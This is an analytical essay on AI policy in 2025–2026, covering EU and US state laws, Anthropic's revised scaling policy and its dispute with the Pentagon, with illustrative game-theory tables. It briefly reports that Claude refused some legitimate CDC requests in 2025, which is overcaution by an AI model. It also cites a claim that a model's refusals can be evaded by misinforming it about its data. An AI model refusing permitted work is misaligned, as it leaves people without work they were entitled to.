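Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the code in full, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

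Companies that signed the code got a simpler relationship with the European Commission, which said it would judge them by whether they followed it. Companies that didn't sign would have to prove their compliance in some other way and could expect more requests for information. The Commission also promised to be patient during the first year with signatories that had not yet put everything into practice, as long as they were acting in good faith.

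The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, so a fine is probably the more believable threat.

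By December 2025 Mistral had published none of the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, yet it signed the European code, which requires such a framework from developers of the most powerful models. Mistral may have acted because of a legal duty when a voluntary promise had not been enough. But it is a French company with more to lose in Europe than most, and the code lets developers give their framework to the Commission without publishing all of it.

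### California and New York turn promises into duties

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

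New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Before signing, she negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Legislators drew on companies' voluntary promises when they wrote these laws. Anthropic's safety policy was one of the models for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, and Anthropic (2026) counts all three among the policy's successes. The company says that giving legislators something to copy was one of its aims. By contrast, economists who studied self-regulation expected companies to use early promises to prevent laws.

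A law that enforces a company's own promises may also lead it to promise less. Suppose an ambitious pledge is worth 5 to a developer in reputation, and the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of having to break it. If the developer would lose 20 by breaking it, the expected loss is 2, and the pledge is worth making. If the law raises that loss to 80, the expected loss is 8, and the developer leaves the pledge out. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. One reason is that the laws define catastrophic risk differently from its own policy, but the separation also leaves it freer to change its voluntary commitments.

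Chinese developers depend on the state for more than the absence of a strict law. China's July 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a general licensing requirement that had been in the draft, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and a duty to respect "core socialist values". Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China has regulated leniently to give its companies a short-term advantage. Abiri also cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts. Because the Chinese government can tighten the rules without a contested vote, it has less need to threaten a law, so the chance of legislation is a poor measure of the pressure on developers there.

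### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that general promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the whole industry protect models from theft by the most capable states, and does not promise to do so alone.

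Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
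| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

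Anthropic also found that its danger thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such trials end. Some of the planned safeguards looked impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" as a further difficulty.

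Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gave less weight to politics. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he attributes the rewrite mainly to design flaws in the old policy and says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much stronger defences against misuse, because many departments had to work towards one clear goal. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the policy's next level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models in that time without a pause or something close to one, potentially for years. He did not think Anthropic should do that while others carried on.

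#### The critics' reading

Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Williams and Freund describe complaints that the company had let people believe the pledge was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The policy had always contained an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover cases where a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company made smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level in advance, and in May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand.

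Williams and Freund's best criticism is that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did. For instance, it could have promised to keep a minimum number of staff on safety work, or to require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have made it fall behind its rivals. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Anthropic's donation that month was a step in this direction.

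Anthropic replaced the pledge with public but non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Outsiders must review a report only if it concerns a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Williams and Freund add that the reports' contents look broadly similar to what SB 53 and the European code already expect companies to give governments, though they value Anthropic's decision to publish its reasoning. They came to see the rewrite more favourably, mainly because they thought the goals and reports helped to make up for what it had dropped. Losing the pledge worried them less than it might have, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

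#### What a conditional promise reveals

Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old rule, two equally advanced developers would both start with strong safeguards and have no reason to lower them. Under the new rule, both would start with weaker safeguards and could wait for each other indefinitely, even if each was willing to match the other.

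Conditions also make a promise harder to check. An observer might think there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer is sincere and a 20 per cent chance that it has a clear lead. A sincere developer would delay a dangerous model only if it had the lead, and an insincere one would never delay. If no delay follows, the observer should lower the estimate of sincerity only from 40 to about 35 per cent, because the developer may not have been ahead. If the promise had been unconditional and the model clearly dangerous, the absence of a delay would have shown that the developer was insincere.

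Anthropic judges whether its conditions hold, usually without seeing its competitors' unreleased models. A government that tested every leading model could judge this much better, and a law that bound every developer could help bring about the second condition. The promise is therefore partly an offer to governments. It is also easy to revise. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions since February.

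### When a weak rule lowers safety

Anthropic's argument implies that rules help most when they bind everyone whose conduct matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* reaches a related conclusion about companies that work on the same product in turn. A builder makes a general model, and an adapter turns it into a specific product, such as one for hospitals. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The builder then decides how much safety work to do, and the adapter decides how much to add. They share the revenue, and if either drops out, both get nothing.

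Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 20, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the number of units it adds.

| Rule | Builder's safety work | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Adapter must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Adapter must reach 20 | 5.9 | 20 | 166 | 0 |
| Builder must reach 10, adapter 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

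The weak rule in the second row lowers safety because the builder can stop work and leave the adapter to meet the minimum alone. In this example, any minimum between 7.5 and 10 that applies only to the adapter has that effect. A strict rule that applies only to the adapter raises safety, but the builder does just enough work to keep the adapter in business and takes all the profit.

With suitable minimums for both, each company earns more than it would without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. A promise alone couldn't achieve this, because once the builder had done its 10 units, the adapter would earn 125 by adding only 5, instead of 100 by adding the promised 10, and the builder would be left with 50. The rule benefits both companies because it stops the adapter from breaking its promise. In the simulations in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, weak rules could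 still backfire when the companies were free to renegotiate how they shared the revenue.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all put duties on builders, and in the model a rule for the builder alone never backfires. The risk of backfiring would be greater if Congress overrode the state laws on builders and left only weak rules for the hospitals and banks that adapt their AI models. The model assumes that an adapter can make up for safety work the builder has skipped, which may be impossible for some dangers. It also leaves out competition between builders, which Anthropic gave as its main reason.

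### Threat, competition or a promise falling due

The record partly fits the prediction. Anthropic withdrew a burdensome promise that no law required, but kept meeting the duties that California and the European Union imposed. However, the weaker threat evidently didn't weaken every promise. Several companies published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, just after Trump had revoked Biden's order, and federal testing continued.

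Competition explains the rewrite at least as well as the weaker threat of a law does. Suppose a company keeps a promise that costs it 20 because the expected cost of a law is 30. By Segerson and Miceli's formula, it will drop the promise if the expected cost of the law falls to 10, or if stronger rivals raise the cost of keeping the promise to 50. From outside, the two cases look the same. The two causes are also connected, because a law that bound every rival would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. Anthropic had already widened its escape clause in 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Both changes are easier to explain by competition than by a change of president.

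Another possibility is that Anthropic changed its promise because it might soon have to keep it. The pledge to pause required little of Anthropic in 2023, when the dangerous models seemed far away, and much more once its leaders thought those models might be two years off. This would have happened under any government. Karnofsky's account of design flaws is compatible with this explanation, since the flaws became serious only as the next level came closer. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, since the first weeks of the new administration, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

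Demand for military work could also change promises. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, when it faced no threat of a law requiring such a pledge. But in the same weeks that Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments, it refused to give up two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. It was evidently not dropping every promise that could hurt its business. Keeping the restrictions meant it might lose a customer, whereas it believed that it could lose its place among the leading developers if it paused.

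## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, January to March 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's less demanding safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon continued to use Claude in a war after the designation.

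Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating by email since December. A court filing made their emails public on 30 June (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, 2026). The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on those emails and on statements from both sides. Much of it comes from Anthropic's witnesses, whom the Pentagon often did not contradict.

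### From a contract revision to a deadline

Anthropic's two limits predated the dispute. The military had used Claude since 2024 under a special usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those limits were in place when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

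Michael remembers a much longer list of restrictions. In a podcast interview that CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, he described 25 pages of them, including bans on managing a battlefield and on defending against a missile attack. He was describing the contracts he found when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, while Anthropic was describing what was left after its concessions, so the two accounts may be compatible.

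The talks went badly in early December, when Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him to call them if that happened, although he would have had only two minutes to shoot the missile down. He says Anthropic later denied this.

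The misunderstanding, if it was one, may have come from a concession that Michael described to the court. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but the Pentagon would have to request them by phone in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a claim to approve military decisions, since Anthropic would have to grant each exception. His example also included a person at the controls, so it would not have involved a fully autonomous weapon as Amodei defined the term in February.

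Amodei fell ill in December and the talks stalled. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The order gave them 180 days and told them to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. So when Michael wrote on 14 January to restart the talks, he had little authority to accept anything less. Amodei replied the next day with a detailed proposal, which he presented as advice about how the models fail, not as a judgement on military operations.

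The dispute was public by mid-February. An official told Axios that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic and was making the same demand of four developers (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). That night Amodei emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). In private the two men remained polite and kept exchanging drafts.

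At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would name it a supply chain risk. He might instead make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

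| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth announces the designation and says military contractors may do no business with Anthropic |
| 27 February, within hours | The Pentagon announces an agreement with OpenAI |
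| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memo setting out the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that "we are very close here"; Anthropic receives the designation letter; the press obtains an angry memo that Amodei had sent to his staff |
| 5 March | Amodei apologises for the memo's tone and says Anthropic will sue |

Trump acted more than an hour before the deadline, although Anthropic had already given its answer. Semafor reported that the leaked staff memo led officials to go through with the designation. But Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the leak, so the memo more likely damaged the agreement Michael thought was close.

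The formal designation was also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which had told contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The designation excluded the company from contracts involving national security systems. Amodei stressed the difference on 5 March to reassure customers, and Michael said soon afterwards that Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets.

### The Pentagon's case

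Michael argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses AI, according to a person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Voters can replace a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can refuse to pay for an operation, but neither can remove a software company's chief executive. Michael pointed out that Boeing does not tell the military where to fly the planes it buys.

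Limits that look clear in a contract can also be hard to apply in combat. CDR Salamander, who planned operations in Kabul, compares Anthropic's terms with the conditions countries placed on the troops they sent to Afghanistan. In his example, a commander has 2,500 soldiers in a district but can use only 100 for combat. If several AI suppliers each set their own terms, an officer might have to remember during an attack which model could help with which task.

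A supplier's veto is a risk even if the supplier means well, because new managers may reinterpret the terms once the military depends on the product. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during an operation, and later explained that an executive had raised the matter with a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to stop the operation. A commander could still reasonably wonder what would happen if the company did object.

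In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency suspected bad intent. But the episode gave officials a reason to worry that a company's safeguards could interfere with legitimate government work.

All of this is a good reason to change supplier but a weaker reason to punish the old one, because the Pentagon could have let the contract end and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the handover. Michael had a reason for going further. He said on a podcast that he didn't want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons for him if Anthropic's culture had given the model a "policy bias". Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have stopped Lockheed from doing so. But his concern does not explain why an agency with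 no part in weapons had to stop using Claude too.

### Anthropic's case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. A developer also knows of failures in its model that a customer may discover only through an accident.

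He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Suppose an analyst needs a working day to do this for one person. A thousand analysts would need about four years to cover a million people, so the work limits how many people the government can watch. (The numbers here and in the following examples are illustrative.) AI could remove that limit without any change in the law.

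A promise to stay within the law therefore gives little protection where the law has a gap. The government can also easily change some of the other rules. According to RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, Amodei argued in his leaked memo that Hegseth could unilaterally change the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons.

Anthropic could also complain of hold-up, because it had built special models for national security customers under terms that included both limits, and the Pentagon then asked it to remove those limits. The limits gave the company little practical control. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off after delivery.

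The weakness in the argument about weapons is that someone still has to decide when a model is reliable enough. If Anthropic decides, it has something close to the veto Hegseth objected to. The Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests before using each model, and they know more about combat than Anthropic does. On surveillance, the Pentagon could reply that filling gaps in the law is Congress's job.

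Several members of Congress agreed with that last point without siding with the Pentagon. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. A letter described in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) argued that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights. A law could have set the limits Anthropic wanted without giving the company a veto, but Congress could not have passed one in three days.

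### When refusing an ultimatum pays

The ultimatum resembles a simple game. The developer first accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the government can back down, switch suppliers, or switch and punish the developer with a designation. Suppose the contract is worth 5 to the developer, keeping its limits is worth 30, and a designation would reduce its payoff by 60.

| Developer's choice | Government's response | Developer gets |
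|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Keeps the contract | 5 |
| Refuses | Backs down | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Refuses | Switches supplier | 30 |
| Refuses | Switches and punishes | 30 − 60 = −30 |

If the developer expects to lose the contract either way and puts the probability of punishment at *p*, refusing is worth 30 − 60*p*. This is more than 5 when *p* is below 25/60, or about 42 per cent. If the developer expects the government to back down whenever it doesn't punish, the threshold rises to about 46 per cent. Losing the contract hardly affects the choice because its value is so small compared with the other two numbers.

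The proportions are roughly realistic, since Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the contract's value. Nobody can put a dollar figure on the limits, whose value depends partly on how others would react if the company dropped them.

Keeping the limits is more valuable to a developer if dropping them would drive away staff. Suppose those staff are worth 20 to the developer, so that keeping the limits is worth 50. The developer then does better by refusing if the chance of punishment is below 75 per cent. If refusing also attracts customers worth 10, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. A developer that values its limits at more than 65 should refuse even if punishment is certain.

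Amodei evidently thought that staff mattered to his rival as well. In the leaked memo, which Gizmodo quotes, he claimed that officials and others had assumed Anthropic's real problem was satisfying its employees. He rejected that description of Anthropic, but if officials believed it, they may have expected the company to accept wording that would reassure its staff without restricting the Pentagon much.

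Customers' reactions were mixed. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store, and Anthropic's projected annual revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion, according to Parameter. The company was already growing fast, so the refusal can't explain all of the increase. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and PPC Land reports that three other deals fell through. In the example, if worried businesses raised the cost of a designation from 60 to 100, the threshold would fall from 92 to 55 per cent.

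The calculation also assumes that accepting would keep the developer safe. The District Court later concluded from the government's filings that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms on 27 February. The Pentagon had told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. If a developer that accepted still faced a 20 per cent chance of losing the contract and being designated a risk, accepting would be worth −8, and refusing would be the better choice up to a 63 per cent chance of punishment. But this risk is inferred from a legal argument made months later. Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way out, and Anthropic had no clear reason in February to doubt this.

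#### Why a government would carry out the threat

Punishing a developer can look irrational for a government that has already found another supplier. Suppose switching is worth 28 to the government, but switching and punishing is worth only 22 because of lawsuits and disruption to contractors. A government dealing with only one developer should then just switch.

But the Pentagon was making the same demand of other developers. Suppose three of them are still deciding, and each acceptance is worth 15 to the government. If punishing the first developer makes each of the others 20 percentage points more likely to accept, the government gains 3 × 15 × 0.2, or 9, more than the 6 it loses. The gain would disappear if the punishment made good suppliers avoid government work. Trade associations warned the court that their members now feared similar treatment.

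Anthropic had reason to fear the threat, because Hegseth had made it in person and set a precise deadline. It also had reason to doubt he would carry it out, since no American company had ever received the designation and the military relied heavily on Claude. Amodei wrote that the threats did not change Anthropic's position, which suggests that the company valued its limits very highly or that it thought punishment less likely than it turned out to be.

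### Threatening to compel and to exclude

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the threats can still work together, since each makes refusal worse for the company. A government might sensibly plan to exclude a supplier if it can find a replacement and to compel that supplier if it can't.

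The Pentagon's threat to compel supply was evidence that it depended on Claude. Suppose observers first thought there was an even chance that the Pentagon would need Claude for months. If it did, it might threaten compulsion 60 per cent of the time; if it could replace Claude at once, it might do so only 10 per cent of the time. The threat should then raise observers' estimate of the probability of dependence to about 86 per cent.

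Hegseth's claim to have many other suppliers was weaker evidence, because he had a reason to say it even if it was false. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) observes that being the only supplier on some classified systems gave Anthropic leverage but also exposed it to pressure. Michael has since said that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes senior officials realising how indispensable Anthropic was. So the Pentagon may not have understood how much it depended on Anthropic until shortly before it tried to stop.

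On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth issued orders that combined the two threats. They excluded Anthropic permanently but also told it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. They never used the Defense Production Act, and did not need it for the transition because Anthropic volunteered to continue.

Amodei promised on 26 February to keep Claude available for as long as required, and on 5 March to provide it at nominal cost. This reduced the risk to soldiers but gave up Anthropic's best means of pressure, because the Pentagon had much less to fear from a break if it could keep using Claude during the dispute. The promise was also a form of reassurance, since a company planning to exploit the military's dependence would have been less likely to make it.

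### OpenAI's agreement and the Pentagon's alternatives

OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon a second developer for its classified networks. Sam Altman said it had much the same principles Anthropic had asked for. It prohibited mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own technical safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and policy to define the limits.

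The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's because a limit that refers to current law lets the government decide what the limit means, while one that goes beyond the law gives the supplier a say. The technical safeguards in OpenAI's agreement could still stop some lawful uses, if the safeguards worked and the Pentagon let OpenAI control them.

In the leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as mostly "safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* (2026). RoboRhythms reports that he argued a user could get round a model's refusals by misinforming it about the data it was analysing. He was writing about a rival on a very bad day, and he later said the memo did not reflect his considered views. But the objection doesn't depend on his motives, since a model often has no way to check where its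 data came from.

Within days OpenAI changed the contract to state that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Altman conceded that OpenAI had acted too hastily, according to Parameter, and he opposed penalising Anthropic. The amendment addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described, which shows that the Pentagon was willing to accept some written limit on its use of purchased data.

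Anthropic had reportedly been close to an agreement on the same subject. According to Coinlive, Amodei's memo claimed that near the end of the talks the Pentagon asked to delete a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, which he found very suspicious. The Pentagon may have had a more innocent reason, because foreign intelligence agencies also analyse bulk data and some of it concerns Americans. Both reports of the request are based on Amodei's account.

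The agreement made it much easier for the Pentagon to insist. Suppose Claude is worth 40 to the Pentagon without limits and 30 with them, and a break with Anthropic is worth only 10 because there is no replacement. Under the formula for when to insist, the Pentagon should do so only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that Anthropic will give way. If a new supplier raises the value of a break to 28, that threshold falls to 17 per cent.

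The agreement improved the Pentagon's prospects more than its position that week, because the contract did not immediately give it a working replacement for Claude. Anthropic's offer to keep supplying Claude covered the months until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon also knew more about its alternatives than Anthropic did. The agreement came within hours of the designation, so talks must have begun earlier, and Anthropic probably could not tell how close they were to a deal.

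### Using Claude after the break

The military kept using Claude after the break, including in operations against Iran, but other agencies stopped much sooner. The State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI within days, and the Treasury removed Claude within a week. Their uses were less sensitive, and they could choose from many commercial products. The difference supports the view that the Pentagon's dependence came more from its classified systems and how it had organised its work around Claude than from Claude being irreplaceable for ordinary office tasks.

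The continued use of Claude also casts doubt on the claim that Anthropic might sabotage the military. An agency that expected sabotage would normally remove the product at once, especially in wartime. But officials may have thought that removing Claude suddenly was more dangerous than using it for a few more months. The models already in use could not change by themselves, and Anthropic could not access them. Officials who worried mainly about what Anthropic might put into its next model could therefore have phased out the current ones gradually without contradicting themselves.

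Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable risk, he wrote that he had reviewed a draft with lawyers and thought an agreement was very close. A new contract would have brought in the same future models that were supposed to be dangerous. He may have thought better terms would remove the risk, but the Pentagon later told the court that its concern did not depend on the contract.

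The Pentagon's interest in Anthropic's next models also limited what it gained from the break. According to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), by late March new models were likely to make the government more eager for some kind of deal, but OpenAI's wording was unlikely to satisfy Anthropic. The government could replace the version of Claude it already had, but it could not be sure that another developer would match Anthropic's next model.

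### Why the talks failed

Private information explains part of the failure. Each side had reason to think the other would give way. The Pentagon knew about its talks with OpenAI, and Anthropic knew how much it was willing to lose to keep its limits. Neither could learn the other's position from its public statements, since a bluffer would have said much the same. If this was the main problem, a deal should have become easier once both had shown that they would accept a break. That roughly matches what happened, since Michael and Amodei nearly reached a deal within a week. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that the two sides were still negotiating the day after the designation letter arrived. But they did not reach an agreement, so something else must also have stood in the way.

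Each side also distrusted the other's promises. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would reinterpret its terms during an operation, and Anthropic feared that the government would stretch the meaning of "lawful". A contract could not fully settle either fear. Anthropic had another reason to insist on a written limit in February. Its bargaining position would weaken as the Pentagon brought in more suppliers, but a written limit would have stayed in force after its monopoly ended.

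The Pentagon's timing fits this explanation less well. A party whose alternatives are improving should normally wait. Michael says he wanted more time, but Hegseth forced a decision before any replacement was working. Hegseth may have thought the agreement with OpenAI and six more months of Claude were enough, or cared more about ending a public argument than getting the best terms.

The two sides had room to compromise on the limits themselves. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions and offered exceptions to the rest, and the Pentagon accepted written limits from OpenAI. It was harder to compromise on who had the final say, but they could have used an outside arbitrator or let the limit on weapons expire once Claude passed an agreed test. Public statements made such compromises more difficult. Hegseth had declared that the Pentagon's position would never waver, and Amodei had refused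 on grounds of conscience, so either would have lost face by retreating. Schelling's theory recommends this kind of public commitment, but each man made his too late to force the other to back down.

Principle may explain Anthropic's conduct just as well as any of these. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic* that Amodei's position on the two limits stayed consistent throughout the emails. The company had also kept the same limits since 2024, when it was much smaller, as one would expect if it would not give them up for any realistic offer. But the limits were becoming more valuable to its reputation, and nobody had seriously asked it to give them up before. The District Court later found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. That would explain why they went beyond switching supplier, but not why the earlier talks failed.

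Anthropic may have refused because it underestimated the risk of punishment, or because it judged the risk correctly but did not believe that the Pentagon would respect a weaker agreement. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations. Internal estimates from before 26 February and the last drafts from early March could help to distinguish them. If the only remaining disagreement was about a few words on bulk data, the parties were probably arguing about what each would do with the freedom those words gave it. If they had agreed on the words and still did not sign, the leaked memo or the politics around the designation would be a better explanation.

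## Restricted models and the export order, April to July 2026

The Pentagon could break with Anthropic in March because it expected other developers to replace Claude. In April, Anthropic announced a model that no rival could yet match. Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company offered it only to selected organisations. The White House soon resumed talks with Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model's successors, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. The two sides settled 18 days later.

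### Was holding back Mythos a costly signal?

Anthropic named its restricted release Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the project began with 12 American technology and financial companies. Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The partners were to find and repair flaws in their own products before criminals got hold of a comparable tool.

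Whether this was good evidence of caution depends on what Anthropic gave up and what it got in return. Suppose holding back a model loses a developer 10 in revenue but brings publicity and influence worth 6. (The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.) A developer that cares only about money would release the model, while one that also values preventing attacks at 5 would hold it back. If the publicity and influence were worth 12, both developers would hold it back, and observers could not tell them apart by that decision.

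The lost revenue is hard to estimate, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and some customers would have bought those instead. The influence is easier to see, because White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Dario Amodei in mid-April, about six weeks after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Fox News reported that officials were reconsidering whether the model was too important to ignore. But much of this influence probably came from the model's capabilities, since the White House would have had at least as much reason to call Anthropic if the company had released such a model to everyone.

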